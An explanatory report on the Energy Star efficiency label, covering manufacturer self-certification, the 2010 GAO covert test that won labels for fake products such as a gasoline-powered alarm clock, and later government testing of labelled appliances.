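# Self-certification versus third-party verification in the Energy Star program

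## What is Energy Star, and how did manufacturers certify their own products?

Energy Star is a voluntary US government label for products that use less energy than conventional models and work at least as well. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created it in 1992 for computers and monitors, and later extended it to products such as refrigerators, furnaces, televisions, light bulbs and windows. By 2009 the program listed over 40,000 models from more than 2,400 manufacturers, according to *Energy Star Program* (2010), an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. In most categories, manufacturers tested their own products or hired a laboratory to do so, declared that the products met the requirements, and could attach the label without independent confirmation. Since 2011, an outside organization has had to certify each product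 before its maker may label it.

EPA's authority came from section 103(g) of the Clean Air Act, in which Congress told the agency to develop non-regulatory ways of reducing air pollution. A label that steered shoppers toward efficient products qualified because power plants burn less fuel when appliances use less electricity. Participation was voluntary. In 1996 the Department of Energy (DOE) became EPA's partner, and the agencies divided the products between them. *The Department's Management of the ENERGY STAR Program* (2009), by DOE's Office of Inspector General, listed windows, dishwashers, clothes washers and refrigerators among DOE's categories, while EPA kept electronics and heating and cooling equipment.

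Congress wrote Energy Star into law in 2005 and told EPA and DOE to preserve the integrity of the label. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), a 2009 agreement made EPA the lead agency, and under a March 2026 agreement, primary management was to move to DOE.

### The specification and the federal minimum standard

An appliance sold in the United States may face two efficiency thresholds. By law, a manufacturer may not sell a model that misses the federal minimum standard. Congress set up the system of standards in 1975, and DOE revises the figures. The Energy Star specification is stricter and voluntary, and a model must meet it to carry the label. GAO put the usual gap between the two at 10 to 25 percent.

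Suppose the minimum standard allows a refrigerator of a certain size to use 500 kilowatt-hours a year and the Energy Star specification allows 400. A model that uses 450 is legal but does not qualify for the label. If its maker reports 390, the model gets the label anyway, and a regulator who enforces only the minimum standard would find no violation.

Some Energy Star categories have no federal minimum efficiency standard. In 2006, EPA left six of its 48 categories out of its own testing because federal standards already covered them. Computers and televisions were not among the six, so only the Energy Star specification separated efficient models of those products from inefficient ones.

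The agencies followed six principles in setting the required efficiency level. National energy savings had to be significant, product performance had to be maintained or improved, and buyers had to recover any extra cost within a reasonable time. More than one technology had to be capable of reaching the level, at least one of them non-proprietary. Energy use had to be measurable by testing, and the label had to distinguish products from one another. EPA typically aimed for a level that the best 25 percent of models could meet.

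As manufacturers improved their products, more models qualified, and the agencies had to tighten the specification to keep the label meaningful. They were often slow to do so. More than 90 percent of computers met one version of the specification before EPA replaced it. That version covered standby power, and EPA said it needed time to find a fair way to measure a computer in active use. DOE officials knew that about 90 percent of compact fluorescent bulbs qualified, and they told the department's auditors that they would have liked 100 percent. A truthful Energy Star claim therefore meant that a product met the current specification, but not always that it was among the most efficient on sale.

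### What the label is worth

Over 65 percent of US households recognized the Energy Star label in a 2006 survey, according to EPA's *Supporting Statement for Information Collection Request* (2007), the agency's request for approval of the program's paperwork. Manufacturers use the label to market their products, and a shopper who trusts it may pay a higher price in return for lower electricity bills.

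The government added financial incentives of its own. Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, federal agencies must buy products that either carry the label or appear on a DOE list for federal buyers, unless the head of the agency justifies an exemption in writing. The economic stimulus law of 2009 raised the tax credit for efficient home improvements to 30 percent of their cost, up to $1,500 in total. GAO listed furnaces and geothermal heat pumps among the Energy Star categories whose buyers could claim a credit. The same law put nearly $300 million into state rebates for people who bought new Energy Star appliances. Manufacturers could also claim tax credits for making efficient washers, dishwashers and refrigerators. Those credits had their own legal definitions, but products that met the Energy Star specification often met them too.

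According to EPA's *Supporting Statement A*, a later paperwork filing, more than 840 utilities, governments and nonprofits also use Energy Star in their own efficiency programs, which reach roughly 97 percent of households. A wrong efficiency figure can therefore cost taxpayers or utility customers money even if they never buy the product.

Buyers are unlikely to notice when a manufacturer understates a product's energy use. A shopper can see a refrigerator's size, finish and price, but measuring its energy use takes a test under fixed conditions. To qualify a commercial ice machine, for instance, a company had to report its energy use per 100 pounds of ice, measured under a named industry standard, on EPA's *Qualified Product Information Form for Commercial Ice Machines*. Few restaurant owners could repeat that measurement. Household electricity bills don't help much either, because they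 cover the whole house and don't show what each appliance uses. When some labelled refrigerators turned out to use over twice the energy their maker had claimed, it was a rival manufacturer that alerted DOE.

### Two kinds of certification

Buyers cannot check the claim, so someone has to vouch for it. Under *self-certification*, the maker of a product declares that it meets the requirements, and the owner of the label accepts the declaration without checking it. Under *third-party certification*, an organization independent of the maker reviews the test evidence and decides whether the product meets the requirements. EPA described its change of system in much the same way in a later filing, explaining that companies had declared for themselves that their products qualified and would now obtain certification from an outside body before they used the label.

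A manufacturer that hired an outside laboratory to test its product was still certifying the product itself, because it chose the laboratory, read the result and signed the declaration. EPA's ice machine form had a line for the tester, where the company entered either the name of an independent testing firm or the words "Self Tested". The form also required a laboratory report, but a report from the manufacturer's own laboratory would have met that requirement.

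### The procedure before 2011

A manufacturer began by signing a partnership agreement with EPA or DOE. The packet asked for the company's name, its contacts and the product categories it wished to enter, and the company sent it to the agencies' contractors online or by post. Contractors did much of the program's work: of EPA's Energy Star budget of about $50 million in 2006, some $38 million went to contractor support, as the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, reported in *ENERGY STAR Program Can Strengthen Controls Protecting the Integrity of the Label* (2007). By signing, the company, now a "partner", agreed to:

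- test its products by the method in the specification;
- send EPA a list of qualifying models, with whatever summary data the specification called for;
- report every year how many qualifying units it had shipped;
- put the label on qualifying products only, and follow the rules on how to display it.

These were promises about the company's future conduct. None of them committed it to an inspection of its laboratory.

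The program then gave the partner a username and password for My Energy Star Account, a restricted part of the website that held the logo files. Under the program's protocols, a partner was to receive this access only after its first product had qualified, but GAO found that the program granted it earlier.

Next the company tested its model, in some cases using only a single unit. If the unit passed, the company could start using the label at once, because EPA considered a product qualified as soon as it passed its maker's test, even if the agency had not yet received the result. Most partners had to update their list of models only once a year, so a labelled product could be on sale for up to a year before EPA had any data on it. Program staff told the EPA Office of Inspector General that reviewing the data first would take too much time and labour. The delay also gave EPA a less accurate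 picture of the market. In a May 2006 store survey, the agency found 21 television models that always carried the label but were not on its list. It said 17 of them met the specification but their makers had not finished the paperwork.

To report a model, the company filled in a Qualified Product Information form. On the two-page form for ice machines, the company gave the model's name and number, its performance figures, who had tested it and when, and where the label would appear, and declared that the information was accurate. EPA estimated that the task took 4.85 hours on average. Makers of office equipment and home electronics could instead report their models on a web page called the Online Product Submittal tool.

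The online tool was automatic. EPA officials told GAO that the agency had designed it to reduce administrative costs, and that a specific review took place only when unusual data triggered a programmed flag. Such a check can catch a misplaced decimal point or a wild exaggeration, but not a false number that looks ordinary. A company that wants to cheat has good reason to choose an ordinary-looking number, and it can see what its competitors claim on the published list. Contractors reviewed the forms that arrived by e-mail, and their scrutiny varied by category.

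EPA or its contractors then added the model to the public list on the Energy Star website, where shoppers and purchasing officers looked for qualifying products. After that, the partner had to send updates and yearly shipment figures to the program. EPA wrote to partners about the shipment figures in early February, set a deadline of March 31, suspended companies that missed it, and ended their partnerships in early June if they still had not reported. However, the EPA Office of Inspector General found no formal quality assurance plan for the efficiency figures.

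The procedure closed at the end of 2010. EPA told partners in a letter that it would accept the old form and the online tool until December 31.

### Which products already needed outside evidence

Manufacturers could generally certify their own products, but some categories had stricter terms. The table lists the main cases from the last years of the old system.

| Product | Agency | Evidence required before listing |
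|---|---|---|
| Compact fluorescent bulbs | DOE | Test results from an accredited independent laboratory |
| Windows, solid-state lighting | DOE | Tests by an independent testing service |
| Ventilating fans | EPA | Entry in the registry of the Home Ventilating Institute, an industry testing body |
| Room air cleaners | EPA | A file number from Underwriters Laboratories, a safety testing company, for ozone emissions; energy figures from the maker |
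| Roof products, home light fixtures | EPA | A test report with the form |
| Refrigerators, clothes washers, dishwashers, room air conditioners, water heaters | DOE | The maker's own declaration |
| Computers, monitors, televisions | EPA | The maker's own declaration |

Complaints explain at least part of the pattern in the table. EPA said it asked for test reports on roofing and light fixtures because manufacturers in those industries mistrusted one another's figures and wanted more verification. Complaints about the performance of lighting products also led to a separate program, set up in 1999, that bought lamps and fixtures in shops and tested them. Energy use does not explain the pattern, because the appliances that use the most electricity in many homes are near the bottom of the table.

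### How officials defended the system

EPA let manufacturers certify their own products in the program's early days because it did not want to create a bottleneck that would keep efficient products off the market, according to *Energy Star to Require Third Party Testing*, an article in the heating and cooling trade publication ACHR News. The program also had to attract companies because it was voluntary. DOE officials told their inspector general in 2009 that independent testing would cost too much, that manufacturers would balk at it, and that the industry policed itself.

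Cost was a reasonable argument against EPA testing every model at its own expense, but it did not rule out charging manufacturers for the tests, as the program has done since 2011, or justify how little EPA spent on samples. EPA's two rounds of sample testing, one of 16 computers and one of 20 monitors, cost about $24,000 each, or $1,200 to $1,500 a model. At that rate, testing all 40,000 listed models once would have cost around $50 million, as much as EPA's entire Energy Star budget for a year. But in 2006 the agency set aside only $70,000 for verification testing, less than 0.5 percent of its product labelling budget, compared with 35 percent for outreach.

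In its 2007 reply to the inspector general, EPA also argued from precedent, pointing to the yellow EnergyGuide label, which shows an appliance's energy use, and the nutrition label on food. Consumers used both every day, and both relied on manufacturers' figures without prior approval. EPA added that in fifteen years nothing had suggested that self-certification was unreasonable. The inspector general replied that its objection was to EPA testing too little to know whether the system worked, not to self-certification itself. This was the stronger argument, since EPA had run no tests of its own for the first ten of those fifteen years. The inspector general's office had also warned in 1997 that rising demand for labelled products would put manufacturers under pressure and increase the risk of misuse. EPA's comparison also has a weakness, because the other labels report a number across a whole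 range of products, whereas Energy Star is pass or fail, so a company just short of the threshold gains a great deal from a small exaggeration.

Besides trusting manufacturers, officials relied on several safeguards, most of which took effect after a product was on sale.

Officials expected manufacturers to test competitors' suspicious products and report false claims, because manufacturers had laboratories, knew the test methods and lost sales to cheating rivals. A company that expected this would hesitate to cheat. Rivals did sometimes act, as the refrigerator complaint that reached DOE shows. But when the EPA Office of Inspector General asked for evidence of self-policing in 2007, program officials produced none. Manufacturers also have little reason to test the products of a small company that takes no business from them, or to complain about a practice they share.

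**Tests of products on the market.** From 2002 EPA paid independent laboratories to obtain products from the marketplace and test them, usually choosing best sellers. If a model failed, its maker had 30 days to send further evidence. If that did not clear the model, EPA took it off the list, allowed six months for the sale of existing labelled stock, and then required retailers to cover the label on whatever remained. The threat to manufacturers was modest because EPA tested few models and those that failed could still be sold with the label for six months. By the end of 2006 EPA had tested about 160 models in nine categories, when the lists held some 44,000. That is fewer than four in every thousand, though best sellers were more likely to be tested.

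EPA also left 14 of its 48 categories out of this testing because it relied on federal standards, industry certification schemes or the lighting program to cover them. The industry schemes were voluntary, and EPA could not show the inspector general that it received or reviewed their results.

Twice a year, EPA's contractors visited selected retailers in ten metropolitan areas and compared the labels on products with the official list of qualified products. The agency also checked print advertisements every month and the internet every quarter. Because Energy Star is a registered trademark, EPA could take legal action against a company that used it without permission. These checks could expose a label on a model that had never qualified, but not a false efficiency figure, because a product with a false figure was still on the list.

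The declaration on the form warned that intentionally giving the government false information is a crime under the False Statements Act. EPA and DOE officials told GAO that the possible legal costs would deter manufacturers, and they may well have deterred companies with a reputation and a legal department. But the law punishes only intentional falsehood, and the declaration covered only what the signer knew, so a good-faith error or a generous reading of the test procedure would probably escape. Prosecution would also require someone to discover the falsehood, and the program did little to look for false statements. Some forms did not carry the warning. GAO investigators, who obtained the label for 15 products that did not exist, noticed that the warning they had to accept cited Title 19 of the United States Code, although the False Statements Act is in Title 18.

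## What did the 2010 undercover investigation do, and what did it find?

From 2007 onward, government auditors and a consumer magazine warned that Energy Star had no reliable way to catch false claims. In June 2009, GAO investigators began to test this. They invented companies and 20 products, applied for the label, and had obtained it for 15 of the products by March 2010.

### Warnings from 2007 to 2009

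The EPA Office of Inspector General concluded in August 2007 that EPA had no reasonable assurance that self-certification worked. EPA tested few products, and its method made the results hard to interpret. In five of the ten rounds of tests, the laboratories measured only one unit of each model, so they could not tell a faulty unit from a faulty design. Staff chose best sellers to test in seven rounds and used their own judgement in the other three.

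In April 2003, the shop visits had found that 43 percent of the television models that did not qualify carried the label at least some of the time. The figure was 44 percent that October. Most of the mislabelled models had qualified under an earlier specification, but 18 percent had never qualified. By May 2006 the overall figure had fallen to 21 percent. EPA could not document what it had done about the cases it found, and it did not track repeat offenders. The agency disputed many of the inspector general's conclusions and said it had already acted on many of the recommendations. The inspector general disagreed and left the issues open.

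In October 2008, *Consumer Reports* criticized the program for lax specifications, test procedures that had fallen behind the technology, and reliance on manufacturers to report one another. According to Facility Executive's *Consumer Reports Finds Energy Star Program Standards Lax and Tests Out-Of-Date* (2008), the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union, wanted independent verification of test results, more spot checks and a label with letter grades. Kathleen Hogan of EPA responded in Grist that a growing share of qualifying products was a goal of the program, not a sign of lax requirements. EPA conceded that it might need to improve testing. In December, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Validate Reported ENERGY STAR Benefits* (2008) examined the savings that EPA credited to the program.

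After the 2007 findings about EPA, the Department of Energy (DOE) drew up a plan to strengthen its own part of the program. In October 2009, its Office of Inspector General found that DOE had not carried out the plan. DOE had also asked a panel of outside experts to review the program. In October 2008, the panel named the lack of control over testing and certification as the most significant shortcoming. It concluded that self-reporting was unreliable for some products and had led to wrong test results. The panel included manufacturers, which makes its finding harder to dismiss as uninformed.

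DOE's auditors found gaps in the store checks too. The department relied on EPA's visits, which skipped three of DOE's eight product categories. In each category EPA covered, the number of manufacturers' products under review fell from four in 2001 to one in 2008. After the 2008 visits, DOE told EPA about four refrigerators that might have carried the label wrongly, but never followed up. DOE generally accepted the criticism and pointed to its September 30, 2009 agreement with EPA to improve testing and monitoring.

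The auditors had worked mainly from records and interviews, so they could show that officials did little checking but not what would happen if an applicant lied.

### How the investigators designed the test

Senator Susan Collins of Maine, the senior Republican on the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, asked GAO to investigate Energy Star. GAO ran a covert test, in which officials pose as applicants to see whether a program's controls stop false claims. The investigators first read published audits and the consumer press to learn where the program was weak. They then tried to get invented companies accepted as Energy Star partners and invented products certified.

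They then set up four manufacturing companies under names nobody could trace to GAO. Each company had a website, a rented mailbox as its address and a mobile phone. The fax numbers on the websites were out of service. On the partnership form, the investigators gave basic contact details, an invented contact person and the product categories the company wanted to enter.

EPA and DOE accepted all four companies within two weeks. No official called them or visited their addresses, and in two cases nobody looked at the company's website before approving the company. All four soon had access to the logo files, although none had a qualifying product yet. A dishonest company could have put the label on its goods without ever submitting a product. One version of the logo was available without an account, on the forms for clothes washers, dishwashers and refrigerators.

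For the second part, the investigators chose 20 products from lists of what federal agencies buy. They favoured products that could earn tax credits and included some in categories with a control that might block a false application. EPA was responsible for 16 of the products and DOE for four. The energy figures on every application met the specification, so an official could catch a false one only by checking whether the figures were true or the product existed.

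The claims became less plausible as the investigation went on. The first applications copied the efficiency of products already on the Energy Star list. Some later ones claimed to beat every listed product, and toward the end the investigators submitted an obviously absurd product. Jonathan Meyer, one of the investigators, said in Graham's radio report *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that the ordinary products had passed without any real scrutiny, so the team submitted odder ones to see what might arouse suspicion.

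### The results

The program approved 15 of the products and rejected two. It had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended, and GAO withdrew them. In the table, "outside verification" means the program's rules required some confirmation from an organization independent of the applicant.

| Product | Agency | Outside verification required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer monitor | EPA | No | Approved within 30 minutes |
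| Clothes washer | DOE | No | Approved the same day |
| Refrigerator | DOE | No | Approved and listed within 24 hours |
| Dishwasher | DOE | No | Approved within a day |
| Boiler | EPA | No | Approved within one business day |
| Water cooler | EPA | No | Approved within four days |
| Furnace | EPA | No | Approved within a week, after five attempts to submit it |
| Light commercial heating and cooling unit | EPA | No | Approved in about a week |
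| Metal roof panel | EPA | No | Approved in about a month |
| Printer | EPA | No | Approved after a month |
| Dehumidifier | EPA | No | Approved after an exchange of e-mails |
| Geothermal heat pump | EPA | No | Approved; no questions about its efficiency |
| External power adapter | EPA | No | Approved |
| Gasoline-powered alarm clock | EPA | No | Approved; no questions about its description |
| Room air cleaner | EPA | Yes | Approved in 11 days |
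| Ventilating fan | EPA | Yes | Rejected |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | DOE | Yes | Rejected |
| Decorative light string | EPA | Yes | No answer |
| Battery charging system | EPA | No | No answer in over three months |
| "Electric office hammer" | EPA | No | No answer in over three months |

Five of the approvals took about one working day or less, and three of them were for large household appliances under DOE. Nobody could have obtained even a real refrigerator and measured its energy use in that time.

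According to the eligibility GAO recorded for each product, buyers of nine of the 15 approved products could have claimed a federal tax credit or a state rebate. The refrigerator, washer and dishwasher also met the terms of the federal tax credit for manufacturers of efficient appliances.

### Where the controls failed

The computer monitor was approved fastest, qualifying half an hour after the company submitted the form. Program staff had urged the company to hurry if it wanted the monitor on the official list before the 2009 holiday season. Monitors were among the program's first products, and EPA had tested samples from the market in 2003 and 2006. But 18 years after the program started, GAO's investigators pointed out to the agencies that there was still no one to verify a manufacturer's figures before a product qualified.

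The most famous product was the gasoline-powered alarm clock. The investigators submitted it through EPA's automated web tool as a clock radio with the model name "Black Gold". They gave its size as 18 inches high, 15 inches wide and 10 inches deep, about the size of a small generator, and described it as "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". The tool compared the energy figures with the specification and flagged no problems. Those figures may not have looked suspicious, since a clock that burns gasoline need not draw any current from the wall, but the description and dimensions were warning signs. EPA officials told GAO that probably no one had read the description, because the energy figures were plausible.

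*Audit Finds Vulnerability of EnergyStar Program* (Wald, 2010) reports a different account from Maria Vargas, an EPA official who worked on Energy Star. She described the automated tool as a preliminary screen and said that a person reviewed every product the program certified. Senator Collins replied, "I don't think I'd admit that." If nobody had read the application for the gasoline-powered clock, EPA needed to add human review, but that would not be enough if a reviewer had read and approved it. EPA's explanation to the investigators fits the record better, since the agency had built the tool to save the cost of individual reviews.

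The dehumidifier did prompt a check. The investigators claimed an energy factor (the amount of water a dehumidifier removes for each unit of electricity) 20 percent better than that of the best model on the Energy Star list. Someone at the program thought the figure excessive and e-mailed the company to ask whether it was correct. The company replied that it was, sent no evidence, and got the label. The reviewer had spotted the right problem but asked only the company, which had a reason to give a false answer. The check may have worked well enough for honest mistakes, such as typing errors.

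The geothermal heat pump did not prompt even an e-mail, although its claimed efficiency was at least 20 percent above that of similar listed products and the federal tax credit for such heat pumps had no upper limit.

The room air cleaner got through several controls. The photograph on the company's website showed an electric space heater with a feather duster and strips of flypaper attached. The site also lacked a disclaimer that the program required. EPA officials conceded to GAO that their review of the website had either failed or never taken place. The investigators also did not fill in the Underwriters Laboratories file number for ozone emissions on the application form. When officials asked about it, the company said by e-mail that the product met the standard, and EPA approved it without obtaining the number.

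EPA also approved less comical products that did not meet its other requirements. It approved the printer without the product literature that its own rules called for, and the water cooler although the company's website did not mention water coolers. The investigators had to supply test results for the metal roof panel, so they made some up, and EPA accepted them. The roof panel is probably the most instructive case, because it shows that requiring documents achieves little when nobody checks where they come from.

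### What outside verification changed

The 20 products fall into two groups, according to whether the program's rules demanded confirmation from an independent organization.

| Outside verification | Products | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Not required | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

The agencies gave the label to every self-certified product they reached a decision on, including the alarm clock. Of the products that required outside verification, they decided on three and rejected two.

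Four products is a small sample. If the two rejections had been spread at random over the 20 products, both would have landed among those four about 3 percent of the time (6 of the 190 possible pairs). That makes luck an unlikely explanation, although the calculation treats the products as interchangeable, which they were not. Better evidence is that both applications failed because the outside confirmation was missing.

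The investigators stated on the form for their ventilating fan that the Home Ventilating Institute, whose registry EPA relied on for fans, had tested it. An EPA reviewer checked with the institute, learned that it had never tested the fan, and rejected the application. The reviewer could catch the false claim by consulting a source that the applicant did not control, without measuring anything or knowing much about fans.

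EPA could also have checked the air cleaner, by asking Underwriters Laboratories whether it had a file on the product. Officials asked the company instead. The written rule was much the same for the fan and the air cleaner, since both needed confirmation from a named outside body, but the officials differed in whom they asked. Even after a proper check, a company with a genuine file number could still have exaggerated its air cleaner's efficiency, because the number concerned only ozone.

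The light bulb is slightly weaker evidence than the fan. DOE rejected it because the company had not provided the required test results from an accredited laboratory. This shows that DOE enforced the requirement, but not whether it would have noticed a forged report. For the decorative light string, the investigators did send EPA forged results from an invented accredited laboratory, but EPA never answered, so it is unknown whether officials would have checked that the laboratory existed.

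GAO concluded that Energy Star needed at least some third-party testing to be a certification program at all. The comparison supports this, but an outside body protected the label only when officials got their information from that body, not when they accepted the applicant's account of its findings.

### What the test could not establish

Newspapers led with the 15 approvals out of 20, but that figure is not a failure rate for the whole program, because the investigators did not draw their products at random from the 60 or so categories. They chose them based on their subsidies, their place on federal purchasing lists and the controls they might meet. A selection with more light bulbs and windows would probably have produced more rejections.

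Even a perfectly representative test of this kind would measure how often false applications succeed. The share of labelled products that are false, which matters more to a shopper, also depends on how many companies lie. Suppose the program approves every truthful application and three-quarters of the false ones. If one application in a hundred is false, fewer than 1 percent of labelled products are false. If one in five is false, the share is about 16 percent. The investigation can't show which case is closer to the truth, because the investigators submitted all of its false applications themselves.

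The investigation did not measure the energy use of any real product, so GAO could not say whether any refrigerator or television on sale used more energy than its maker claimed.

The investigators also did not evaluate the safeguards that applied after a product went on sale, as their report acknowledged. Their products existed only on paper, so competitors and laboratories could not buy and test them. If the products had been real, these safeguards might have caught some of the false claims.

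The test also could not measure how far the False Statements Act deterred real companies, because government investigators on an authorized assignment had no reason to fear prosecution. The investigation shows that false claims would usually succeed, but not how many companies would be willing to make them.

Despite these limits, the findings apply to more than fraud. The officials who approved the false figures could not tell whether they were lies, honest mistakes or the product of a badly run laboratory, so a manufacturer who sincerely believed a wrong number would have won approval just as easily.

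### How the agencies replied

GAO presented its results to EPA and DOE before publishing them. Officials of both agencies agreed that the program relied on self-certification for most products, and pointed to the controls that applied once a product was on sale. EPA said it tested only high-volume products because of limited resources and other priorities.

The investigators answered that they had not tested these controls and could not vouch for them, and that the inspectors general of both agencies had recently found no robust process for testing products on the market. They also objected that such controls begin to work only once a product is on sale, when people may already have bought it. GAO thought the program should stop false claims before they put any consumer at risk. It supported the agencies' plans, already under way, to require testing by independent laboratories before certification.

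When the report came out on March 26, 2010, Vargas instead told Wald that the approvals had caused consumers no problem because the products never existed. She said there had been "no fraud" and doubted that many of the 40,000 genuine products carried the label wrongly.

Vargas was right that no consumer had lost money on a gasoline-powered clock, but this was a weak defence of the program, because a real company with false figures would have used the same forms and met the same reviewers. Green Building Advisor, a trade website, remarked that her comment mostly seemed to draw attention to the lack of testing before certification. Two of the sham companies also received inquiries from real firms that had found them on the Energy Star website, and one firm wanted to place large, recurring orders for the power adapter. GAO cited these requests as evidence of how much buyers relied on a company's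 place on the list.

Her second point, about the genuine products, was more substantial. In April the agencies told Waters (2010), in *Energy Star program is under fire*, that 98 percent of the products in a recent review had met or exceeded the requirements. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) had similarly found that almost all the labelled products in its sample passed. Neither result contradicts the undercover findings, because a program can have weak checks on applications even if most applicants are honest.

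EPA and DOE said in a joint statement on the day of publication that consumers could have confidence in the label, but admitted that the report raised important issues (Frommer, 2010, *Energy Star fails GAO's fraud test*, Associated Press). They stressed the efforts they had already begun. According to Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack*, they had taken action against 35 manufacturers in four months for violating efficiency standards, and DOE had begun testing about 200 models of six common appliances at independent laboratories.

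### Reaction in Congress and outside government

Collins called the results "astounding". In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Uncovering Flaws in the Energy Star Program*, a column under her name, she argued that buyers might pay extra for an appliance that saved them nothing, while their taxes paid for the rebates and credits that encouraged them to buy it. She also said, in the Los Angeles Times' *Phony products get U.S. energy-efficiency label*, that companies that did make efficient products could lose out on price to unscrupulous ones. She wanted more third-party verification and told Government Executive that she would look for changes that were "more than window dressing".

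Collins also wrote that it took the investigation's alarming results to make the agencies move quickly. The dates only partly support this. EPA and DOE had signed their agreement on better testing in September 2009, and EPA had published a plan for independent testing in December, about three months before the public heard of the alarm clock. But DOE had promised improvements in 2007 and failed to deliver them, so a published plan did not guarantee action. After the investigation, according to Graham, the agencies began requiring a complete laboratory report before approving a product. The investigation seems to have sped up a change that the agencies had already planned because of the earlier audits.

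Gene Rodrigues, who ran customer efficiency programs at the utility Southern California Edison, told Wald that he hoped the report would be a wake-up call for the people in charge, because his industry needed a strong federal certification program. In *Undercover Investigation Faults Energy Star Program*, an ABC News report (Leamy, 2010), Gregory Kutz, the GAO official in charge of the investigation, said that the public had a right to know what the program was and what it wasn't, and that for many products it was self-certification. Shoppers had little chance of discovering this, since the label looked the same on a light bulb that an independent laboratory had tested as on a refrigerator whose maker had only filled in a form.

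Consumer Reports had asked for independent verification in 2008. Its deputy home editor, Celia Kuperszmid Lehrman, told Waters that she was most disturbed by how quickly the fake products had appeared on the Energy Star website, where shoppers would assume they qualified. She did not think companies were defrauding the program on a large scale, and the magazine's own tests had given her no reason to suspect it.

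## Were real products failing while manufacturers certified themselves?

GAO's covert test did not show how often real products fell short of the specification. Two government offices bought and tested labelled products on a useful scale in the last years of self-certification, with very different results. The EPA Office of Inspector General tested electronics and found that 98 percent of the units met the specification. DOE tested household appliances and found that 18 percent of the models missed the specification by more than 5 percent in an initial check.

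### The inspector general's tests of electronics

The EPA Office of Inspector General checked whether manufacturers' own test results were reliable. Between December 2008 and February 2009, it chose 20 labelled models in each of three categories and bought two units of each online, 120 units in all. The categories were computer monitors, printers and "DVD products", which in this sample meant CD players, stereo amplifiers and receivers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, had tested all of them by June 2009. The evaluation cost $489,338, about seven times what EPA had set aside for verification testing in 2006.

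Of the 120 units, 118 met the specification. The other two were printers of the same model, which took longer to switch to sleep mode than the specification allowed. By July 2009 that model was no longer on the Energy Star list. The 98 percent figure that the agencies gave the press in April 2010 probably came from these tests.

These test results are the best evidence for self-certification. The staff bought the units themselves, so manufacturers could not supply specially chosen ones, and NIST had no stake in the outcome. The same office had criticized EPA's controls two years earlier, but it now reported no evidence that self-certification let substandard products into the program.

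Most of the products passed comfortably. The audio products averaged 0.56 watts in standby mode, against a limit of 1 watt. The monitors beat their requirement by 16 to 55 percent and the ink jet printers beat theirs by 7 to 88 percent, though one laser printer passed by only 2 percent. A manufacturer has no reason to exaggerate the efficiency of a monitor that beats the requirement by 16 percent. The tests therefore show that manufacturers were honest about products that qualified, but not whether they were honest about products that fell just short.

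The sample also covered only three of about 60 categories, all of them electronics under EPA, and none of the refrigerators, washers or air conditioners that DOE managed. Staff picked models partly because major retailers stocked them, which would tend to leave out small and obscure brands. Sixty models were too few to give a precise failure rate. Even if staff had drawn them at random, one failure would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent in these categories.

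The inspector general still asked for more testing, but mainly because of products without the label. Staff had also bought 30 unlabelled units, and 18 of them met the specification: eight of the ten monitors, six of the ten audio products and four of the ten printers. Two of the unlabelled audio units used less standby power than 38 of the 40 labelled ones.

This mattered for the savings EPA credited to the program. EPA took the energy use of an unlabelled product, subtracted that of a labelled product that only just qualified, and multiplied the difference by sales. The estimate is too high if unlabelled products are nearly as efficient as labelled ones, and too low if labelled products are more efficient than the label requires. The inspector general found signs of both errors but did not calculate their net effect, and recommended that EPA check its figures by testing labelled and unlabelled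 products on the market.

EPA accepted the recommendation but rejected the reasoning behind it. Elizabeth Craig, an official in EPA's air office, replied that buyers of labelled products got the efficiency they expected, while unlabelled products might or might not be efficient. The failure rates support her, at 40 percent for unlabelled units and under 2 percent for labelled ones. However, most of the unlabelled monitors could have earned the label, so the label told shoppers little about which monitor to choose.

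### DOE's tests of household appliances

The Department of Energy (DOE) launched its pilot testing program in March 2010. The tests supported state rebates for efficient appliances and would check whether products met both the Energy Star requirements and their makers' published ratings (DOE, 2010). The product types tested accounted for at least a quarter of a typical homeowner's energy bill, according to ACHR News (2010).

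DOE aimed to test 20 percent of the models in each category and chose them at random, as the DOE official Richard Karney (2010), in *ENERGY STAR Testing*, explained. It counted versions of a product with the same energy characteristics as a single "basic model". DOE bought the products itself and sent them to five independent laboratories with no ties to appliance manufacturers. Testing then had two stages:

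1. In a spot check, a laboratory tested a single unit. If the unit was no more than 5 percent worse than the specification, DOE took no further action.
2. If it was worse than that, DOE bought more units of the same model, up to seven, and compared the average with the specification. How far the average had to differ from the specification to settle the matter depended on how much the units varied. If the first few units left the result unclear, DOE tested more.

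When a model failed testing, DOE reported it to EPA, which could remove the label. If a single unit also missed the federal minimum standard, DOE referred the model to its own lawyers. It did not publish results for models that passed, because its earlier tests of light bulbs had given the successful brands what it considered an unfair market advantage.

The Department of Energy (2012) published these results for 239 models. Where it gave two different figures, the table shows both.

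| Product | Models tested | Failed the spot check | Met the specification after more tests | Referred to EPA | Not tested further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators | 76 | 11 (14%) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Freezers | 18 | 5 (28%) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Clothes washers | 39 | 6 (15%) | 3 | 2 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Dishwashers | 10 | 2 (20%) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Room air conditioners | 77 | 20 (26%) | 4 | 13 or 9 | 3 or 7 |
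| Tankless gas water heaters | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage gas water heaters | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 239 | 44 (18%) | 12 | 24 or 19 | 8 or 13 |

The 18 percent is only an initial failure rate, because 12 of the 44 models met the specification once DOE had tested more units. DOE referred between 19 and 24 models to EPA, or 8 to 10 percent of those tested, some of them without completing the extra tests. However, some suspect models never received a final result. DOE at first told manufacturers immediately when a model failed a spot check, and they often stopped making it before DOE could buy more units. DOE later waited for the results of further tests before telling them. Seven air conditioners were also unavailable for more tests, after manufacturers had discontinued many models that used an older refrigerant, R-22. A reasonable estimate for these appliances is therefore that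 about one in ten labelled models did not meet the specification.

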